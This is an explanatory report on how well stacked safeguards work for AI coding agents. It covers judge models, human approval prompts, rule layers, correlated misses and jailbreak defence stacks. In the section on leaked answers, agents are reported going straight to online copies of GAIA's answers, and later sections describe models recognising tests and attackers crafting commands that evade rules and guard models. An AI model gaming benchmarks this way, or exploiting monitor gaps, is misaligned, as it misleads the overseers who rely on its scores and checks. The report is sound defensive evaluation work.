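The judge can also lack the information it needs to assess an action. The command "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the judge isn't given. Wu and colleagues replaced the judge in Claude Code with Caper, which observes the effects of actions, and harm on the 682 tasks fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both judges ran on an OpenAI model, so the comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. By August 2026, Anthropic had given its own judge more context, including whether a repository is public and what would be affected by a command that could discard unsaved work.

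### People as a layer

Auto mode replaces the human approval layer, which has its own miss rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

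| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and auto mode disagreed on 806 commands, and auto mode blocked 800 of them. That split is too uneven to be due to chance. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many.

The artificial setting is a more serious concern. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have looked less closely than a programmer who sees a command to delete her own database. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%.

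The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who got through that many prompts may have been hastier from the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a guard that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer, because false alarms use up the person's attention and can make them miss more of the dangerous actions.

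In ordinary use, people also seem to pay little attention to these prompts. Claude Code's users now approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to object when they have something substantial to judge. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61% of those who carefully review most of the code an agent writes still often approve some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents were no more careful.

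Users can't always spot a dangerous command by reading the approval prompt closely. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but any danger is inside the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that human review had played a part in 105. Of those 105, uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and in 80 the user had set the agent to run without asking.

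Human approval also has a coverage problem, because in practice many dangerous commands would never produce a prompt. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The experiment measured only people who saw the prompt.

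### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least 7 on a ten-point scale, which corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

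Dividing 6.3 by 2.4 gives 2.6, but this is not a risk reduction in the sense defined above, because the sessions did not involve the same tasks. Users chose their own mode, and many may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who does so whenever a session involves live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe. The comparison may also be biased in the other direction, since agents in auto mode work for longer without interruption and have more chances to do damage.

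To interpret the published percentages, a reader would also need to know how often the safety system flags each kind of session. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of the flagged sessions are exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally harmful. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and a model graded the harm.

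Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in the announcement that made it the default. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, did some of the other testing. It attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the judge in response. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened judge caught about half of the new attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic.

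An experiment could settle much of the doubt about the session figures. If Anthropic randomly assigned willing users to one mode or the other and had outsiders grade a random sample of all sessions, neither users' choice of mode nor the flagging of sessions could distort the comparison. The sample would have to be large because serious harm is rare.

### What a layer costs

Nearly everything that passes through a layer is harmless, so the layer adds overhead constantly but is only occasionally useful. Bhowmik measured this overhead by running the four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Two defences that used fixed rules added no tokens. One that used a language model to check whether each new message looked suspicious increased token use by 1.5%, and the filter on retrieved memories increased it by 3.0%.

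None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, though the study was too small to rule out a loss of a point or two. However, the filter made many mistakes that did not affect accuracy. It rejected 2.2% of the memories it checked, and because the agent retrieved ten for every question, 14.9% of the questions lost at least one. A reviewer of 50 rejected memories found good reason for rejecting only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but a right answer became wrong in only three of those 26 cases. The agent usually managed without the missing memory, but an agent that needed it to remember which branches to keep might not.

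Other defences interfere more with the agent's work. Bhowmik cites a test in which a prompt-injection detector's false alarms cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. Caper takes about three seconds to approve a command, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of the 682 tasks with it, compared with 57.4% with no approval step. Part of that gap is tasks the agent declined or paused to ask about, which may be what the user would have wanted.

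Running all four memory defences together raised token use by 4.5%, the sum of their separate increases. At first, the filter failed on every question in this combined setup, because its code expected direct access to the agent's memory and another defence was in the way. Bhowmik noticed because the program crashed, and fixed the fault before the final runs. An earlier version of the code had treated any check that kept failing as an approval. With that version, the same fault would have let every memory through, and the results would have looked normal.

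## How much protection do several layers give together?

If layers missed harmful actions independently, a developer could build an excellent stack from mediocre layers. Three layers that each miss one harmful action in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. But in the invented example of 10,000 actions, the rule layer and the judge together let through 15% of the harmful actions, compared with the 8% expected from multiplying their individual miss rates.

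### The exact joint miss rate

For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula adds a term for correlation:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. The formula follows from giving each layer a score of 1 for every harmful action it misses and 0 for every one it catches. The covariance of the two sets of scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each set has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula. It holds for any two layers that examine the same actions.

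In the example, the miss rates are 40% and 20%, so ρ is (0.15 − 0.08)/0.196, or 0.36. With these miss rates, ρ cannot exceed 0.61, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

Multiplying two layers' miss rates underestimates their joint miss rate if their misses are positively correlated, and the same correlation causes a proportionally larger error when the layers are better. If two layers each miss 40% of harmful actions, a correlation of 0.1 raises their joint miss rate from 16% to 18.4%. If each misses 1%, the same correlation raises it from 0.01% to about 0.11%, an elevenfold increase.

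### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

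Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of them.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch the mistakes only one programmer makes, leaving the shared ones.

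In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 test cases. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The failures came from a few recurring bugs, most of which Ron and colleagues trace to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought the shared faults in their experiment were not caused by the specification.

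Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a larger study with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when a single model wrote all the programs in a group. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style. A second judge made by giving the same model a new prompt is therefore likely to add little protection.

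### Hard cases

Layers can fail together even if their developers work independently and share no code. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this can happen simply because some cases are harder than others.

Suppose that every layer catches all the harmful actions in an easy half, and that each layer independently has a 20% chance of missing each action in the hard half. Each layer then misses 10% of all the actions, and multiplying the miss rates of two layers gives an estimated joint miss rate of 1%. The actual rate is 2%, because both layers miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the hard half. With three layers, the actual rate is 0.4%, four times the estimate of 0.1%.

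In general, if θ is the chance that a layer misses a particular action, the joint miss rate of two layers is the average of θ² over all actions, and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the example, both terms on the right are 0.01. The variance is zero only if every action is equally hard to catch, so any variation in difficulty makes similar layers miss together more often than they would if their misses were independent.

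In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured the size of this effect for seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. As a control, they ran the same attack twice on a model with no defences. The two runs tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get past the model than others. When they attacked each defence separately, no pair of defences had a correlation clearly above 0.62.

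The remedy is to combine layers that are weak on different cases. For example, a second layer might have a 20% chance of missing each action in the easy half and never miss one in the hard half. It would also miss 10% of actions overall, but never the same action as the original layer, so their joint miss rate would be zero.

### One cause, several failures

In a common-cause failure, one event or weakness defeats several layers at once. Two judges that rely on the same company's servers will stop working in the same outage, and if the agent's software treats a missing verdict as approval, every action will pass both layers. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy and that the nuclear industry led in modelling them.

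The simplest model uses a number called the beta factor. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it is the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause. The model assumes that the common cause always takes out every component, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*. For n similar layers, each with miss rate p,

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

If each layer's miss rate p is 10% and β, the share of those misses with a common cause, is 0.1, two layers jointly miss 1.8% and three miss 1.07%. However many layers the developer adds, the joint miss rate stays above βp, or 1%. Multiplying the miss rates of four layers, as if they were independent, would give 0.01%. After the second or third layer, removing the common cause, for example by making the agent stop when a judge doesn't answer, therefore reduces the miss rate more than adding another layer.

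### Rules and judges on the same actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint misses for the kind of stack that might surround a coding agent, using 1,119 test actions, including destructive commands and attempts to leak passwords. Of these, 560 were labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions that deserve a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error counts.

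The stack had a rule layer with 174 text patterns and four LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. The judges did not see the actions' written descriptions, because many of these revealed the threat. Yang scored every result twice, counting "review" once as a catch and once as a miss. The figures below count it as a catch unless otherwise stated.

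Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. Multiplying their miss rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 1.1%, or about six actions, but both missed the same 29, or 5.2%. The rule layer missed 13.4% on its own. Multiplying that by Opus's miss rate gives 1.4%, close to the 1.3% (seven actions) that both missed.

By the formula above, the correlation is 0.43 for Haiku and Opus and about −0.02 for the rule layer and Opus. Across all pairs, correlations between judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, while those between the rule layer and a judge were within 0.04 of zero. The likely reason is that a pattern matcher and a language model have difficulty with different actions. A rule can miss a dangerous command because of unusual wording that a judge can easily interpret.

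Adding Sonnet to Haiku and Opus reduced the joint misses only from 29 to 26. The beta factor model, fitted to the results for Haiku and Opus (β of about 0.46), predicts that a third judge would leave about 27 joint misses.

Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' correlation came from hard cases. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how he measured it and how he scored reviews. He concludes that the data can't establish the exact share, and that the unexplained remainder doesn't prove the judges share another weakness.

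The rule layer had some advantages in this test. Yang had developed it himself, and 930 of the 1,119 actions came from collections that its developers had used to tune or patch the rules. On the remaining set, it missed more than half of the harmful actions. The patches are less of a concern for the correlation, because undoing them changed the verdict on only one harmful action in the larger of the two collections.

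### How many layers is a stack worth?

To compare stacks, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the observed joint miss rate. Suppose each of these imaginary layers has miss rate g. Then n of them would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate P and taking logarithms gives

n_mult = ln P/ln g.

Yang uses the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates as g, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If the two layers miss independently, P is p₁p₂ = g², so n_mult is 2.

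Haiku and Opus both have a miss rate of 0.105, so g is also 0.105, and

n_mult = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) = 1.32.

For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and

n_mult = ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119) = 2.06.

The two judges are therefore worth about one and a third independent layers, and the rule layer with Opus about two.

Two layers that always miss together would seem to be worth exactly one layer, but that is true only if their miss rates are equal. Otherwise n_mult has a higher floor. The joint miss rate can be at most p_min, the miss rate of the better layer, so

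n_mult ≥ ln(p_min)/ln g.

The floor is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus, but it is much higher for very unequal layers. Yang also tested a crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Its pairs with the judges scored between 1.91 and 1.97, and their floors were between 1.83 and 1.88. A developer can learn almost nothing about independence from scores so close to the floor, even though they look nearly independent.

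| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | n_mult | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.36 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 1.69 |

n_mult measures how independent the layers are, not how much protection they give. The rule layer misses fewer actions with GPT-5.5 than with Opus, yet n_mult is lower with GPT-5.5. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful actions would have a perfect n_mult of 2 and still let a quarter of those actions through.

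### Good alone, little use together

Developers usually test a layer alone and report its miss rate. Yang's results show that this rate can be a very poor predictor of how much protection the layer adds to a stack.

If "review" counts as a miss, a stack of the three Claude judges misses 32 of the 560 harmful actions. A developer who added the rule layer to this stack would catch 28 of those 32, while one who added GPT-5.5 would catch only 13, even though GPT-5.5 alone misses fewer harmful actions than the rule layer alone (9.8% versus 13.9%).

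Improving one layer can also add nothing to the overall protection. An extra set of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang combined the improved layer with every possible trio of the four judges, it stopped no additional harmful actions, because every judge had already blocked all the harmful cloud actions that the new rules caught. The crude blocklist did catch a few actions that the judges had missed.

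One unhelpful set of rules doesn't show that extra rules are always redundant. But a new layer can help only with the actions the current stack misses, so a developer has to test it on those actions.

### When a judge asks for a review

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other layer. If a person will examine those actions and stop them, "review" is as good as a block. If nobody is there to do so, it stops nothing. Yang lists five conclusions that depended on this choice:

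| Result | "Review" as a catch | "Review" as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlations with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Misses by the three Claude judges that it catches | 21 | 13 |
| n_mult of GPT-5.5 with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which a rule-and-judge pair clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

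Yang describes all five as reversals, although some are only changes in size. The effect on a purchasing decision could still be large. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge and adds almost as much to the three Claude judges as the rule layer does (21 actions against 22). If "review" counts as a miss, its accuracy is ordinary and it adds less than half as much.

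Counting every action sent for human review as caught assumes a perfect reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, people blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. A reviewer who gets a few flagged actions with an explanation may do much better, but Yang had no data on human reviewers, so he reports results with and without the assumption that they catch everything.

### No detected correlation is not independence

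Yang found no statistically significant correlation between the rule layer and any judge. He does not conclude that they miss independently, because a test with too little data can fail to detect a real correlation. The rule layer and Opus missed seven of the same actions, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6% on actions of this kind. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives 1.4%, but the true rate could be almost twice that.

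To support a claim of independence, Yang tried an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any correlation large enough to matter. He measured correlation with the odds ratio, which is a judge's odds of missing an action when the rule layer also missed it, divided by its odds when the rule layer caught it. The ratio is 1 if the two layers miss actions independently. Before running the test, he decided to count ratios between 0.5 and 2 as close enough to independence.

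None of the four pairs passed. The rule layer and GPT-5.5 had only two joint misses, and the plausible range for their odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02. The data were therefore compatible with GPT-5.5's odds of a miss being anything from about three times lower to ten times higher when the rule layer also missed.

Yang had also set a looser standard, a correlation below 0.30, and all four pairs met it. He rejected it as too weak because a pair of judges that clearly tended to miss together also met it. He claims to have detected no coupling between the rules and the judges. Multiplication may be a reasonable approximation for such a pair at miss rates of around 1%, but it can't support claims of much rarer failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption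 at the failure rates required of life-critical software.

### Judges from different companies

A second judge bought from another company may make many of the same mistakes as the first, even though its model has different training data and designers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models. In one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

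Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is awkward for developers, who would normally choose the most accurate judges available.

Part of the agreement could come from the test itself. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong but is actually right. Kim and colleagues also measured which wrong answer the models chose, whereas the joint miss rate depends on how often two judges are wrong about the same action. Their result makes correlated misses likely but doesn't show how common they are.

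Yang's data are more direct. He added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and tested it on 431 of the harmful actions. With "review" counted as a miss, the DeepSeek judge's pairs with GPT-5.5 and the Claude judges had an n_mult of 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as pairs of Claude judges. Its pair with the rule layer reached 1.83. Using a judge from another company added little independence here, though it may still be worth having, for example as protection against an outage at the first company.

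The correlation also affects tests that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. A developer who measures a stack's miss rate with an LLM grader could therefore overlook the same actions that the stack's LLM judges missed.

### Can another layer do harm?

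The most obvious danger is overconfidence. A developer who multiplied the miss rates of Haiku and Opus would expect about a fifth as many joint misses as actually occurred, and might give the agent access to a live database because of that figure. Knight and Leveson report that similar reasoning led some advocates of N-version programming to argue that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

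False alarms also accumulate. If five layers each block 5% of harmless actions independently, together they block 23%. Independence is a disadvantage here, because layers block fewer harmless actions in total when their false alarms overlap. Yang's rule layer raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, and each of the four main judges shared at most one of them. The rule layer's different method helps it catch harmful actions that the judges miss, but it also means that nearly all its false alarms add to theirs.

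In an extreme case, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their complete stack of seven defences refused 83% of harmless test prompts, although measurements of each defence alone had predicted 60%. Four of the seven defences made almost no difference on a shared set of attack prompts.

Layers can also interfere with each other. A defence that rewrites a prompt changes the next one's input, and in Bhowmik's experiment one memory defence made another crash. If any single layer can block an action, adding a layer can't raise the joint miss rate unless it interferes with the others. Under a majority vote, adding layers can raise the miss rate even without interference. For example, if three judges each independently miss 60% of some difficult kind of attack, a majority vote will miss 65% of those attacks, which is worse than a single judge. If any one judge could block, only 22% would get through.

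### Why correlated layers still help

None of these objections shows that a correlated layer is useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that adding a second layer lowers the miss rate by

p₁ × (1 − probability that the second layer misses what the first has missed).

This is above zero whenever the second layer catches anything that the first lets through. Haiku caught 30 of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, which halved the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. That is far less than the tenfold cut you would expect from multiplying the two layers' miss rates, but many developers would still find it worthwhile.

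The agent-written programs of Ron and colleagues are another example. A single program failed on 387 of the million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. About two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on less than one test in a million, but the vote still removed two-thirds of the failures. Knight and Leveson also said that their result did not make N-version programming worthless, only less reliable than the theory predicted.

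Whether an extra layer is worth its cost depends largely on how common harmful actions are. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and that each one that gets through does an average of €2,000 of damage. In 10,000 actions, adding Haiku to Opus would stop about five more harmful actions, worth about €10,700. Haiku raised false alarms on 4.7% of Yang's harmless actions, so it would also add up to 470 false alarms. It would pay for itself if each false alarm cost less than about €23. If harmful actions were a hundred times rarer, that limit would fall to about 23 cents. At the 1% rate, the rule layer would stop about nine more harmful actions, so it would be worth spending nearly twice as much on its false alarms and upkeep.

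Yang recommends narrowing the candidates to layers that work in different ways, then measuring the complete stack. Only that measurement shows what still gets through and how much harmless work the stack blocks.

The argument is harder to settle when there is an attacker. Someone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that none of them matches. The rule layer would then add nothing to the Opus judge, and the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3% to 10.5% even if the attacker didn't try to fool the judge. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, wherever the data could show a difference, more attacks got through the assembled stack than the separate measurements had predicted. They agree that layering could in principle still help, because an attack has to get past every layer at once, which may be much harder than beating them one at a time.

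## Do test results carry over to real use?

A layer may do worse in use than in testing because an attacker has studied the stack's rules, because the agent's tasks differ from those in the test, or because the company that supplies a judge has changed the model behind it. The test may also score answers wrongly, leak the correct ones, or look so artificial that the agent behaves differently. Researchers have measured examples of all these problems.

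### New kinds of task

Yang's rule layer missed 6.2% of the harmful actions in the collection its developers had used to tune the rules, and 6.1% in another they had used to patch them. On a collection that played no part in building the rules, it missed 46 of 87 actions, or 52.9%, although nobody was trying to evade the rules. Those actions involved cloud accounts, databases and the systems that build and release software, which the default rules don't cover.

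The overall miss rate of 13.4% is therefore an average over one particular mix of actions. For any other mix,

miss rate = Σ wₖmₖ,

where wₖ is the share of harmful actions that are of kind k, and mₖ is the layer's miss rate on that kind. The held-out collection supplied 16% of the harmful actions in Yang's test. If it resembled half of the harmful actions of some coding agent, and the other half resembled the patched collection, the rule layer would miss 0.5 × 52.9% + 0.5 × 6.1%, or about 30%. The formula can't help with kinds of action that nobody has tested.

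The ranking of stacks also changed. When "review" counted as a miss, a rule layer plus one judge beat two judges in all 12 comparisons on the patched collection, but in only one of 12 on the held-out collection. Yang had planned to make the rule layer's advantage a headline result but withdrew the claim.

Yang also ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky command-line scripts from another research team. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Part of the rise in misses may come from the scoring, since Yang assumed that a layer should block every script and counted a warning as a miss. But the misses of the rule layer and the judges also overlapped more than on his own collections, where pairs of them had been close to independent. On these scripts, the pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

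False alarm rates can change just as much. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their seven jailbreak defences to block about 1% of a general collection of harmless instructions. At the same setting, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark, which were written as counterparts to harmful ones.

### Changed models

A judge can change even when the developer using it does nothing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of his judges, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of test actions. Twelve of the switches came after Claude Opus 5 refused. In 36 batches, the only sign of a switch was the field in each call's record that names the model that answered.

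The switches were also unevenly distributed. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the held-out collection, but only 32% of those in the collection used for tuning. Comparing "Opus" on the two collections would therefore have meant comparing different mixtures of two models. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches answered by the more frequent version, which would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions. He instead used all 560 and also reported the two versions separately.

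To see how much the version mattered, he later repeated the test with fixed versions. The results for the Sonnet judge, counting "review" as a catch, were:

| Run | Model | Harmful actions missed (of 560) | False alarms (of 379) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived | Sonnet 4.6, according to the operator | 38 | 6 |
| Main | Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |
| Fixed version | Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 76 |

The newer model missed over four times as many harmful actions as the older one did in the last run. But the two Sonnet 4.6 runs also differed greatly, with 6 false alarms in one and 76 in the other. Between those two runs, the researchers changed the batch sizes, the wording of the instructions and the form in which they were delivered. The data don't show which of these changes was responsible. A miss rate therefore reflects the whole set-up, not just the model's version.

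The pattern of shared misses was more stable. In all three runs, the judges tended to miss the same actions as one another, and Yang detected no such tendency between the judges and the rule layer.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a stack against an attacker raises the question of what to count. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people often treat as one:

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
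|---|---|---|
| Co-vulnerability | Attacks each defence separately | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both defences |
| Co-failure | Sends both defences the same input | Whether one input gets past both |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks the complete stack | What gets through in use |

Suppose one wording of a harmful request gets past only the first of two defences, and another wording gets past only the second. Both defences are vulnerable to the request, but whether the complete stack is safe depends on whether some other wording gets past both. The separate tests didn't include a search for such a wording, or account for defences that rewrite the prompt before the next one receives it. The formula for the joint miss rate of two layers uses co-failure, so figures from separate attacks don't belong in it.

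The baseline for co-vulnerability is 0.620, the average correlation between repeated attacks on the undefended model. The three comparisons behind this average, each between runs of 100 harmful requests, ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Five of the 21 pairs of defences exceeded the average, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the variation between undefended runs. Without this baseline, a developer who saw a correlation of 0.63 between two defences might have concluded that they shared a weakness.

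Most of the correlation arose because the requests differed in difficulty. Among pairs of defences that didn't include the strongest one, accounting for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model removed 71% of the average correlation. Using a statistical model of difficulty instead gave 83%. On a second target, which refused harmful requests more readily, the first method gave only 34%, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for other models.

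In the test of co-failure, two of the defences had a correlation of exactly 1 on 800 shared prompts because neither blocked anything and both passed on the model's own responses. The correlation is therefore not evidence of a common flaw. On the second target, one defence blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all the attacks it stopped would have failed anyway. Running the same prompts on the undefended model reveals both problems.

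When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six defences directly, 57.3% of the attempts succeeded. Their separate measurements had implied a rate of 47.3%, and the best of the six alone let through 64.7%. Stacking therefore lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points instead of the expected 17. With the seventh and strongest defence included, too few attacks succeeded to test the prediction.

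That strongest defence was a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. One automated attacker got past it in 3% of attacks, and another in 19%. The second attacker tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first, so its higher success rate can't be due to more attempts. Against the model without defences, the first attacker succeeded 74% of the time and the second 22%. A developer who tested only with the first attacker, because it seemed stronger, would have greatly overestimated how well the guard works.

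The targets were two small chat models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2, which answered single messages and had no tools. The percentages are not estimates for current agents, which attackers can also target by planting instructions in web pages or files. The three quantities and the comparison with an undefended model still apply to agents.

### Unreliable scoring

Many of these studies use a language model to decide whether an attack or task succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their grader's consistency by having it judge the same response twice, in 6,474 pairs of identical calls. In 17.6% of the pairs the grader changed its score, and in 4.7% it changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded, although they had set its randomness to zero. They then had it judge each response five times and used the majority verdict.

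Grading a response repeatedly makes the verdict more stable but doesn't correct a consistent mistake. One of the two researchers therefore labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher agreed with the grader on 79% of the 80 responses where all five verdicts had matched, but on only 56% of the 341 where they had split, which is no better than chance. The researcher counted 494 attacks as successful, while the grader counted 402. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, and a single annotator can be wrong, but the grader probably understated how often attacks succeeded.

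The grader refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly on harmful text that a successful attack had produced. A second model classified 167 of the 240 as successful attacks. Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have made most of the defences look seven to nine percentage points better than they were.

Such mistakes distort small miss rates most. Let q be the true share of attacks that succeed, s the share of successful attacks that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. The measured share is

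m = sq + f(1 − q).

If a grader recognises 90% of real successes (s) and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes (f), it will measure a true success rate of 50% as 46%, which is tolerable. It will measure a true rate of 1% as 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the apparent successes will be the grader's mistakes. A developer can measure s and f on a sample labelled by people, then estimate the true rate q from the measured rate m using q = (m − f)/(s − f). At low rates, this correction depends heavily on knowing f precisely.

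### Leaked answers

A test can also overstate an agent's ability by giving away the answers. While revising their study of 15 agents, the Princeton team found three ways an agent could get answers or clues in GAIA, the benchmark of research questions.

The most direct leak was a file for each task that held the correct answer next to the question. The software passed the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder that contained the file, so the team removed the answers. The team also removed the benchmark's name from the paths of attached files, because the agent could use it to identify where its questions came from. Finally, copies of GAIA's answers exist on public websites, and agents could look them up because many of the tasks require browsing. The team found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to such a copy, and blocked access to the common ones, but there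 may be other copies that nobody has found.

An agent that looks up an answer can score higher on consistency as well as accuracy, because it copies the same answer on every run. The audit also found faults that had lowered scores, such as a missing software component that made agents fail every task that came with a spreadsheet in a common format.

Tests of defence layers can also leak the answers, which can inflate the results. Yang hid descriptions from his judges, and 126 of the 560 for harmful actions contained a word that revealed the threat. When he showed the descriptions to a judge from DeepSeek on the held-out collection, the number of harmful actions it missed fell from five of 87 to none, and its false-alarm rate fell from 22.4% to 8.6%.

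### Tests that models recognise

A model may notice that it is being tested even without a leaked name. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models detect this. Each model read 746 records of tests and real conversations and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real purpose or an assessment. Each record's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test.

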